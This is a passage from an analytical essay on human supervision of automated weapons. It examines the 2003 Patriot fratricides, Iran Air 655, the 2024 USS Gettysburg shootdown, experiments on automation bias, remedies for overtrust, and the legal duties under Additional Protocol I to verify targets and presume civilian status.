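The weapons control status would have offered the Tornado little protection in any case. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in the invasion and had no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. It could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, which is an exception to all three statuses. Because the Tornado was mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile, even a battery on "weapons hold" could have fired at it. Without the exception, the crew could still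 have treated the label as the hostile identification that "tight" requires.

The RAF board found that the crew had followed the self-defence rules in force when they killed the two allies. US Central Command, which ran the war, reached the same conclusion and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, but the RAF board listed eight kinds of contributory factor, including the American rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

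The British explanation is more useful. Equipment will sometimes fail, so a rule that permits firing when one transponder is broken needs another safeguard. The board's findings suggest several points at which a safeguard could have stopped the attack.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault the crew did not know about | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack |
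| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world | They should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq |
| Time | The crew fired early, as their training had taught them | With a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed |
| Communications | The battery had no direct link to headquarters | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
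| Return route | Its planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were | The jet might have taken a different route |

Waiting was the riskiest of these remedies, because a real anti-radiation missile could have hit the battery in the meantime. Tighter criteria would have been safer, as long as the intelligence about Iraq's missiles was right. A cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure would have added no risk to the battery, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended one after the accident. He also wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off.

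### The F/A-18 near Karbala

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the check worked and how it failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the invasion, led a study of its errors.

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each engagement, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, batteries could stay in automatic mode, but commanders had them put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people time to check the target again.

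On 2 April 2003, 11 days after the first shootdown, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker as it neared the missile's expected position, but no missile was there, and the seeker locked on to White's jet.

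Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile coming towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

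The accounts differ on whether the track came from White's jet and whether anyone meant to order a launch. Hawley offers an explanation of how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary did not address. But his account is personal and came more than a decade later. In both versions, the system or its operators reported a missile where there was none, and the people who could have stopped the attack acted on the report.

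An article in the AI Incident Database gives more evidence of false tracks. It quotes Riggs, a reporter who was with Patriot crews during the invasion. He describes screens showing ballistic missiles that turned out to be friendly aircraft or nothing at all. At one command post, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

Agreement between batteries is poor evidence if they share a cause of error. Suppose each battery reports a false missile for one in every 1,000 harmless contacts (an invented figure). If two batteries made errors independently, both would be wrong about one harmless contact in a million. But if the same interference reaches both, and the second repeats nine in ten of the first one's errors, both will be wrong about 900 in a million. Requiring both to agree would then remove only a tenth of the first battery's false alarms, although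 the agreement might feel like strong confirmation to the operators.

Semi-automatic mode would have stopped the attack if Hawley is right, because preparing a launcher would not have fired it. But if Central Command is right, the operators might have authorised the attack anyway. They would have needed information that could contradict the Patriot radars, such as data from another type of radar or the Navy's knowledge of where its jets were.

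An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### How the Army trained crews to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, which had to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft, where mistakes in identification are more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's rules were too brittle for automatic use against ordinary air threats, and when the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

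In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was lost. He thought the Army came away trusting the mode too much. It then shortened crew training and used less experienced crews. His 1992 paper described the dangers of this approach. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer from the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the invasion.

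Hawley mainly criticises the Army for giving its crews a task people do badly and then preparing them poorly for it. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During long quiet periods, operators lose track of what the system is doing, and they need time to catch up when it makes a mistake. Patriot training concentrated on rote drills, so crews had little practice at recognising a false alarm. Hawley considers a system with an inadequately trained crew fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

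He had predicted the failure he was assessing, so he has a stake in the answer. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews learned to trust the system. The RAF board added that training had focused on generic threats when it should have covered those specific to Iraq.

That trust would have been more reasonable in a war with more enemy missiles. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, only about 0.2% of engagements would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board makes a similar point. Operators may need to trust largely automatic software during a heavy missile attack, but that trust was poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

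### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that commanders banned fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

Under the restriction, Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in the invasion, but they fired no more missiles either. Hawley says that crews often have too little time to ask permission before firing at a ballistic missile, and that it was lucky no more came. The restriction was therefore never tested against the threat Patriot was there to stop. It also limited a defence that had worked well against that threat. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the other as a probable success, and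 none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, and it also recommended fixing systems outside the Patriot battery. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It proposed safe return corridors for aircraft and better data exchange between Patriot, ships and radar aircraft. Humans also misidentified targets. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile system.

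By 2017 the Army had added oversight to engagement decisions and put cases like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors taught operators how to question the system's labels. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But training was not much longer, and operators still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred when tests of new software departed from the script.

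### Iran Air flight 655

In the Patriot cases, crews accepted a false report of a missile, but people can also make the decisive error themselves. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an early version of Aegis, shot down an Iranian Airbus airliner as it climbed over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Wills, an analyst who spoke to Texas Standard, says the people watching the display thought the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending to attack their ship.

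Supporters of greater autonomy can fairly cite this case, because human control did not protect the passengers. A person approving an attack may already hold a false belief, and better classification software helps only if the crew accept its output when it contradicts that belief.

An independent check on the aircraft's altitude could have stopped the attack. Another ship's radar could have shown that the aircraft was climbing, which is hard to reconcile with an attacking dive. Someone with the civil flight schedule could have pointed out that an airliner was due. In either case, somebody would have needed time to object and enough standing for the captain to listen.

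### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

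The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew made the same error as a commander who is sure that no friendly forces are present, even though the ship had transponders, data links and radio to correct it.

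Much of that equipment was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on IFF faults, including out-of-date signals and a failure to match IFF replies with other tracking data. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions, had gone down repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

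Crews can work around a fault they know about, but the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so they had no reason to distrust the missing replies. Air Force Times reports that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The Tornado's crew also did not know that their transponder was silent, but that fault was in the aircraft, while the Gettysburg's was in the ship that fired.

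Investigators still held the cruiser's captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, even though he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him improve it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also blamed others up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

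This judgement differs from the ones on the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had a rule that permitted them to fire and little information that contradicted the label. The Gettysburg's captain had contradictory information available, and people with more experience working together might have shown it to him. The ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that night's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists that lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors on the cruiser did not step in firmly enough.

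The warnings came too late to protect the first jet. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a contact that the system or its operators had earlier marked as a missile. Then someone on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch took almost five minutes to order anyone to cease or hold fire. Both launches came within about a minute, so even an immediate order might have prevented only the second launch, or diverted a missile already in flight.

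Working IFF would probably have prevented the attack. Even without it, a clear report that it was broken would have given the captain reason to seek other evidence, such as a count of aircraft still in the air or a call to the carrier. The investigators concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

A Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's IFF software problem existed across the surface fleet, so other crews had been exposed to the same failure, perhaps without knowing it. The Navy says that since the shootdown it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives.

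## What human supervisors catch and what they miss

The captain of the Gettysburg had full authority to hold fire, but he did not know that the jets his crew was tracking were American. A person in charge of a weapon can prevent a wrongful engagement only if they recognise it in time and have a way to stop it. Human-supervised targeting therefore means that a person with enough information, time and authority approves each attack or can stop it.

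### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor may be able to set limits before launch, approve or veto each attack, or abort one that has already begun. These powers differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An attack that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that the supervisor can only veto or abort goes ahead.

| Power | If the supervisor does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
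| Set limits before launch | The weapon attacks whatever matches within its built-in limits | The limits can't take account of later changes |
| Approve each attack | No attack takes place | Real targets may escape during the wait |
| Veto an attack | The attack goes ahead | So does every wrongful attack that nobody checks in time |
| Abort an attack under way | The attack continues | Only seconds may remain |

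All four powers require evidence beyond the machine's own label, time to consider it, training in how the machine fails, and the authority to refuse. Every power except setting limits also requires a working link to the weapon. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a general framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reduce intervention to two requirements: overseers must understand enough to recognise when to act, and have enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

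Formal authority to refuse an attack may not be enough. An operator whose commander counts attacks per hour, or who has to justify refusals but not approvals, has a reason to let doubtful attacks through. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes a similar effect in high-pressure workplaces, where tight time limits and productivity targets encourage people to routinely accept a system's output.

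A veto works only if all these conditions are met, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a supervisor checks 90% of the wrong proposals in time, recognises 80% of those as wrong, and has a link that delivers 90% of her vetoes. She then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the wrongful attacks. If the drone has no antenna, it receives none of her vetoes and she prevents no attacks. Requiring her approval before each attack is safer in this respect, because the drone doesn't attack if a proposal goes unchecked or the link fails.

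### Sixty-six proposed attacks

In the earlier example of 100 contacts in snow, the drones under "weapons tight" made 54 correct attacks and 12 wrongful ones. Suppose the drones must instead propose these 66 attacks to a supervisor for approval. The table compares two supervisors who each reject 5% of the correct proposals.

| Supervisor | Wrongful attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
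| None | 12 | 0 |
| Mostly defers, rejecting 20% of wrong proposals | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Checks well, rejecting 80% of wrong proposals | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The better supervisor prevents 9.6 wrongful attacks at the cost of 2.7 correct ones. That is worthwhile unless missing a real target is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a wrongful attack. The deferential supervisor prevents only 2.4, so if the two harms count equally, the drones would do slightly better without him. (In practice, someone who approves nearly everything would probably also reject fewer correct proposals.)

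Reviewing 66 proposals takes 22 minutes at 20 seconds each, and two hours and 12 minutes at two minutes each. If the proposals arrive every ten seconds and each check takes 20 seconds, the better supervisor has checked half of them after 11 minutes. If proposals go ahead unless she vetoes them, the six wrong ones in the unchecked half have gone ahead by then, along with 1.2 that she checked and missed. If proposals need her approval, only the 1.2 have gone ahead, but 27 real targets are still waiting for review.

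On a clear day, the same drones propose 54 correct attacks and only two wrongful ones. The better supervisor prevents 1.6 wrongful attacks and still loses 2.7 correct ones, so her work is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least 1.7 times as bad as losing a correct one. Most of the benefit comes on days when the recogniser fails.

On clear days she also has little reason to stay alert, because 27 of every 28 proposals are correct. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the recogniser can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

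### Evidence the machine doesn't have

A supervisor who rejects only 20% of the wrong proposals may be working hard. Suppose snow has hidden the distinctive parts of a combine harvester, and he has only the drone's picture, with a box around the vehicle and the label "armoured vehicle, 0.92". He may well make the same mistake as the recogniser because he is looking at the same picture, and studying it for two minutes instead of 20 seconds won't reveal what is under the snow.

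Other evidence could settle the question quickly. A second drone might have filmed the vehicle leaving a barn that morning, or a map might show that it is standing in a farmyard. Someone who can see the field from a nearby hill may be a better check than three officers looking at the drone's video, because having evidence independent of the machine's matters more than having a person present.

A second reviewer who relies on the same evidence adds little, as with the two Patriot batteries. If she misses nine in ten of the wrongful attacks that the better supervisor misses, 2.16 of the 12 still go ahead, compared with 0.48 if she is equally good and her mistakes are independent.

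A supervisor who looks at the same picture as the machine can still judge it somewhat independently. She knows what farms look like in winter, and she may recognize a bus despite a painted pattern that fools the network. She helps most when the machine's mistake is obvious to a human, but she has the least advantage when the picture lacks the information needed to identify the target.

### Experiments on automation bias

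Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission).

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. The Navy gave its crews a larger role in identifying aircraft, but the Vincennes crew still shot down an airliner that Aegis had correctly identified as civilian.

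These cases show that people can trust a machine too much or too little, and that an organisation's training and procedures affect which error is more likely. They can't show how often either error happens, because accident reports rarely cover the mistakes that operators catch. Experiments can measure these rates, though under artificial conditions.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with their answers at random, after which they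 answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. These figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones. They were somewhat more likely to keep an answer when it was right, but not by enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

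Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident than those who changed it (66 out of 100, compared with 49). This is a bad sign for supervision in snow or poor light, when the person is least sure and the recogniser is most likely to be wrong. Participants also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its answers contained no information.

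Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedure. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They also could not go back to check the symbol.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters had randomly made this advice right or wrong.

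People who knew the least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. This pattern supports the idea that a little knowledge can produce too much trust. But half the advice was correct, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and these rates measure willingness to follow advice better than they measure bias.

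In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, the predicted chance of switching to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The difference is encouraging, but the study doesn't show that military training caused it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and took the test in 2025, three years later. They also scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public, although the analysis adjusted for this. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, so the result may not hold for operators at the end of a long night shift.

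The rates probably understate how often wrong advice overturned correct answers. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice sometimes agreed with a first answer that was already wrong, and the analysis appears, from the counts, to have included those cases. If so, excluding them would raise the rates in both groups.

The same problem affects the study's other headline figure, that 44% of the cadets' responses showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice. The percentage is based on 516 responses, and there would have been about 524 in all if cadets received AI advice in four-ninths of their five easy rounds, as the design intended. The 44% therefore probably includes many cases where a cadet was already right and had no reason to switch.

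Even allowing for differences in counting, the cadets resisted bad advice far better than Holbrook's participants. One likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Neither experiment varied the available evidence while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation needs a direct test.

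Expertise may also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did a task from their own work. Target analysts are specialists, but so were the Patriot crews whom Hawley found too ready to trust their system.

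Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same is true of good results. All three experiments resemble decision support, in which a person answers every question. They show little about how well a person can decide whether to veto an attack in eight seconds after watching a nearly perfect system for six hours.

The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission. Stein's (2026) talk on nuclear regulation, *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes how reviewers can take a system's failure to flag a problem as evidence that there is none. A targeting program that flags hospitals creates the same risk. If it has never learned to recognise a field hospital in tents, the supervisor may take the lack of a warning to mean that there is no hospital at the site.

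### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy is for supervisors to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Stein argues that when people routinely see AI output first, the way they review gradually changes, and they find the change hard to notice. Recording a judgement first at least leaves evidence of what the supervisor thought before the machine influenced them.

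Holbrook's participants answered before seeing the robot's answer, and they still deferred to the robot more than half the time when it disagreed. The experiment had no group that saw the robot's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. It shows that answering first isn't enough if people can then simply change their minds.

Suppose the better supervisor independently rejects 9.6 of the 12 wrong proposals, then sees the machine's labels and reverses 53% of those rejections. She would then approve about 5.1 wrongful attacks in addition to the 2.4 she missed at first, for a total of 7.5. A stricter procedure would require holding fire whenever she and the machine disagree, until someone finds new evidence. This would preserve her correct rejections, but her mistaken ones would delay some correct attacks.

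The software's answer is also hard to hide from her. If it sends her only suspected armoured vehicles, she knows how it labelled each object as soon as the picture appears. A blind review would have to include objects that the software did not select. Adding 66 of them, at 20 seconds each, would double the review from 22 minutes to 44, though she might also spot tanks that the software had missed.

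### Seeded errors and the rejection rate

Trainers can insert fake proposals they know are wrong and count how many the supervisor rejects. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The fakes also make wrong proposals more common, so the supervisor has more reason to keep looking.

If one proposal in 20 is a fake, a batch of 66 real proposals needs three or four fakes, which add about a minute at 20 seconds each. Reliably measuring how often a supervisor catches fakes takes longer, because she has to review 1,000 proposals to see 50 fakes. If she rejects 40 of those 50, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The system must also make it impossible for an approved fake to launch a weapon.

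Fake errors used to train supervisors can only represent mistakes that someone has thought of. A supervisor may learn to catch tractors labelled as tanks and still accept a new kind of error that the system makes when it first snows.

The record of real rejections may help limit a correlated failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for changes across many tasks. In the example, the better supervisor rejects about 8% of proposals on a clear day and 19% in snow. An officer who noticed the jump could ground the whole fleet before the supervisor had finished the batch. The deferential supervisor's rate rises only from about 6% to 8%, which the officer would probably miss.

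### Showing uncertainty

A display can show the recogniser's confidence so that supervisors spend more time on doubtful proposals. Cadets seem able to use such information. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the analyst or program advising them was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public.

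A recogniser's confidence score may be wrong, as it was in the Air Force test that General Simpson described. Displaying that program's scores would have encouraged supervisors to trust its mistakes. A warning that the recogniser wasn't trained on images of snow would be more useful, because it doesn't depend on the recogniser's own estimate.

More information also takes longer to read. According to Tech Policy Press, explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe the 2009 Air France crash, in which a flurry of alerts made it extremely hard for the pilots to recognise that their aircraft had stalled. A supervisor with 20 seconds to decide may need one relevant warning more than a full explanation of how the recogniser works.

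### A minimum decision time

In its April 2026 report *Hands on the Trigger*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require giving human supervisors at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that cannot wait.

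ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that time beyond about seven seconds helps little. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a 2011 Canadian report on combat identification. Understanding the traffic around a car is a poor comparison for deciding whether a distant vehicle is a lawful target, especially when the decision requires a radio call.

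The report's own reasoning also suggests that five seconds is too short. It says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless. ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says time alone is not enough, since operators also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

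Accounts often differ on how much time operators have had in practice. ARI says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the Tornado was hit, but according to the RAF board, the crew had about a minute. In their study of cadets, Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from a program called Lavender.

A legal minimum review time would still prevent the worst arrangements, in which a weapon fires before anyone could object. But if attacks proceed unless a supervisor objects, and 66 five-second review windows open at once, all 66 attacks can go ahead five seconds later. Requiring approval, or allowing each supervisor only one open proposal at a time, would protect people better. With one proposal open at a time, a supervisor would need at least five and a half minutes to review all 66.

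### The cost of slowing down

All these remedies slow the operator, which gives real targets time to escape. Suppose 1% of the remaining armoured vehicles move out of reach each minute, and the better supervisor would approve about 51 correct attacks if none escaped. If she spends 20 seconds on each proposal, about 5 of those 51 vehicles escape before she reviews them. If she spends two minutes, about 23 do.

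In this case the delay comes mainly from the queue, so more staff can shorten the delay. Six supervisors who each spend two minutes per proposal would finish in the same 22 minutes as one who spends 20 seconds. An army would have to find and train the extra people, and give them independent evidence as well as the drone's picture.

Supervisors can also divide their time unevenly. Spending 20 seconds on each of 50 proposals and two minutes on each of the other 16 takes about 49 minutes. They should choose the 16 by something other than the recogniser's score, such as distance from the nearest house, because in snow the recogniser may give high scores to the wrong vehicles.

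Extra staff can't help when a missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds, because they don't make a single decision faster. Supervisors then have to rely on limits set in advance, and to switch off the automatic mode when those limits no longer fit what is in the airspace.

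## What the law and military policy require

When a missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve the defensive shot, a weapon has to operate within limits that people set beforehand. Those people still owe legal duties to anyone who comes within those limits. Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but they are still bound by customary law, the practice that states accept as binding. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of what it took the customary rules to be. Courts and governments often rely on the study, though the US government objected in 2006 to how the ICRC had inferred rules from state practice.

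Four duties matter most for a weapon with an unreliable recogniser.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | ICRC's customary law study |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Article 50(1) | Commentary to Rule 6: assess the evidence, and never attack someone merely for looking suspicious |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57(2)(a) | Rule 16 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected | Article 57(2)(b) | Rule 19, limited to what is feasible |
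| Review new weapons for legality | Article 36 | No rule |

### Doubt about the target

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether soldiers are using them. With a drone's recogniser, the doubt is often whether the shape in the snow is a harvester or a tank. Article 52 doesn't clearly settle that, because nobody yet knows whether the object normally serves civilian purposes. The attacker has to rely on Article 50's presumption about the people inside and on the duty to verify.

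The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the presumption covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

The United States long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Protocol has the same default, but read literally it requires the attacker to resolve the doubt, whereas the American rule requires information that points to a military objective and allows some doubt to remain. If several sources suggest that a lorry is carrying ammunition but there is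 a one-in-five chance that it is carrying grain, an American lawyer could approve the attack more easily than one who applied Article 50 strictly to the driver. Given Britain's declaration, the difference is probably smaller in practice than the wording suggests.

Either reading restricts how an army may choose a firing threshold. In the earlier calculation, someone who thought a missed tank and a wrongful attack were equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5. The drone would then attack even vehicles that were as likely to be civilian as enemy, which is hard to reconcile with any presumption of protection. The rule of proportionality lets attackers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it concerns harm to civilians near a lawful target. It does not permit attacking a vehicle that is probably a bus because missing a tank would have serious consequences.

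An attack on the wrong vehicle may be lawful if the mistake was honest, because lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. That defence weakens when the error was predictable. An officer who knew that only a quarter of a program's confident detections were correct could not reasonably treat its confidence score of 0.9 as verification.

Article 51 also prohibits attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. It sets no maximum error rate. A recogniser that is accurate enough in June may be far too inaccurate in January, so the same drone could be lawful to use in one season and unlawful in another.

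### What this means for a "weapons free" order

Both the Protocol and the American manual prohibit a crew from destroying the unidentified vehicle in the earlier example, which was more than twice as likely to be civilian as enemy, although the definition of "weapons free" alone would allow it. A "weapons free" order is subject to the law, so it can remove a commander's own requirement for positive identification but not a civilian's legal protection.

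The Protocol also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Civilians who stay behind after an evacuation order do not become lawful targets, whether they ignored the order or never heard it. Article 41 also protects soldiers who have clearly surrendered.

A commander who declares a drone "weapons free" therefore has to supply the missing legal conditions another way, such as with a list of permitted target types or an area under constant observation. The problem mostly disappears when the targets are ballistic missiles, because they carry no people.

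### Checking before launch and cancelling afterwards

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people, not software. They must do everything feasible, and treaties on mines and incendiary weapons define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Checking a farmyard is probably feasible if a reconnaissance drone is already overhead and could do it in two minutes, but it may not be if it would take an hour while a tank is shelling a village.

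The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet with a drone that has no antenna, because nobody can recall it. Nobody can recall an unguided artillery shell either, and nobody argues that this alone makes shells unlawful. But a shell lands within a minute or so, near a point that someone chose, while a drone may search for an hour and select the point itself. The longer the drone flies, the less people can infer from checks before launch about conditions at the moment of attack.

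Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. If a commander has two suitable drones and only one can be recalled after launch, the commander may have to choose that one when civilians could enter the area. That argument is weaker if jamming would block the recall signal.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If 50 drones search twenty square kilometres for armour, their commander might treat the whole operation as one attack and make a single legal assessment before launch. If each dive is a separate attack, someone must be able to make a judgement that holds for every dive. The Protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle the question, though Article 51 forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective.

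### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's study did not list this as a customary rule, but the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

When a weapon uses a learned recogniser, the legal reviewer needs to know how often it attacks the wrong thing, and in what conditions. Without figures for snow, a lawyer can only approve the drone for other weather or assume the worst. Retraining creates the same difficulty for lawyers as for testers, and Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. A sensible reading would require a new review whenever an update could change which objects the weapon attacks. Hegseth's September memo set a target of ten days for legal reviews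 of counter-drone weapons, which may be enough time to read test results but not to order more trials.

### Whether a person must approve each attack

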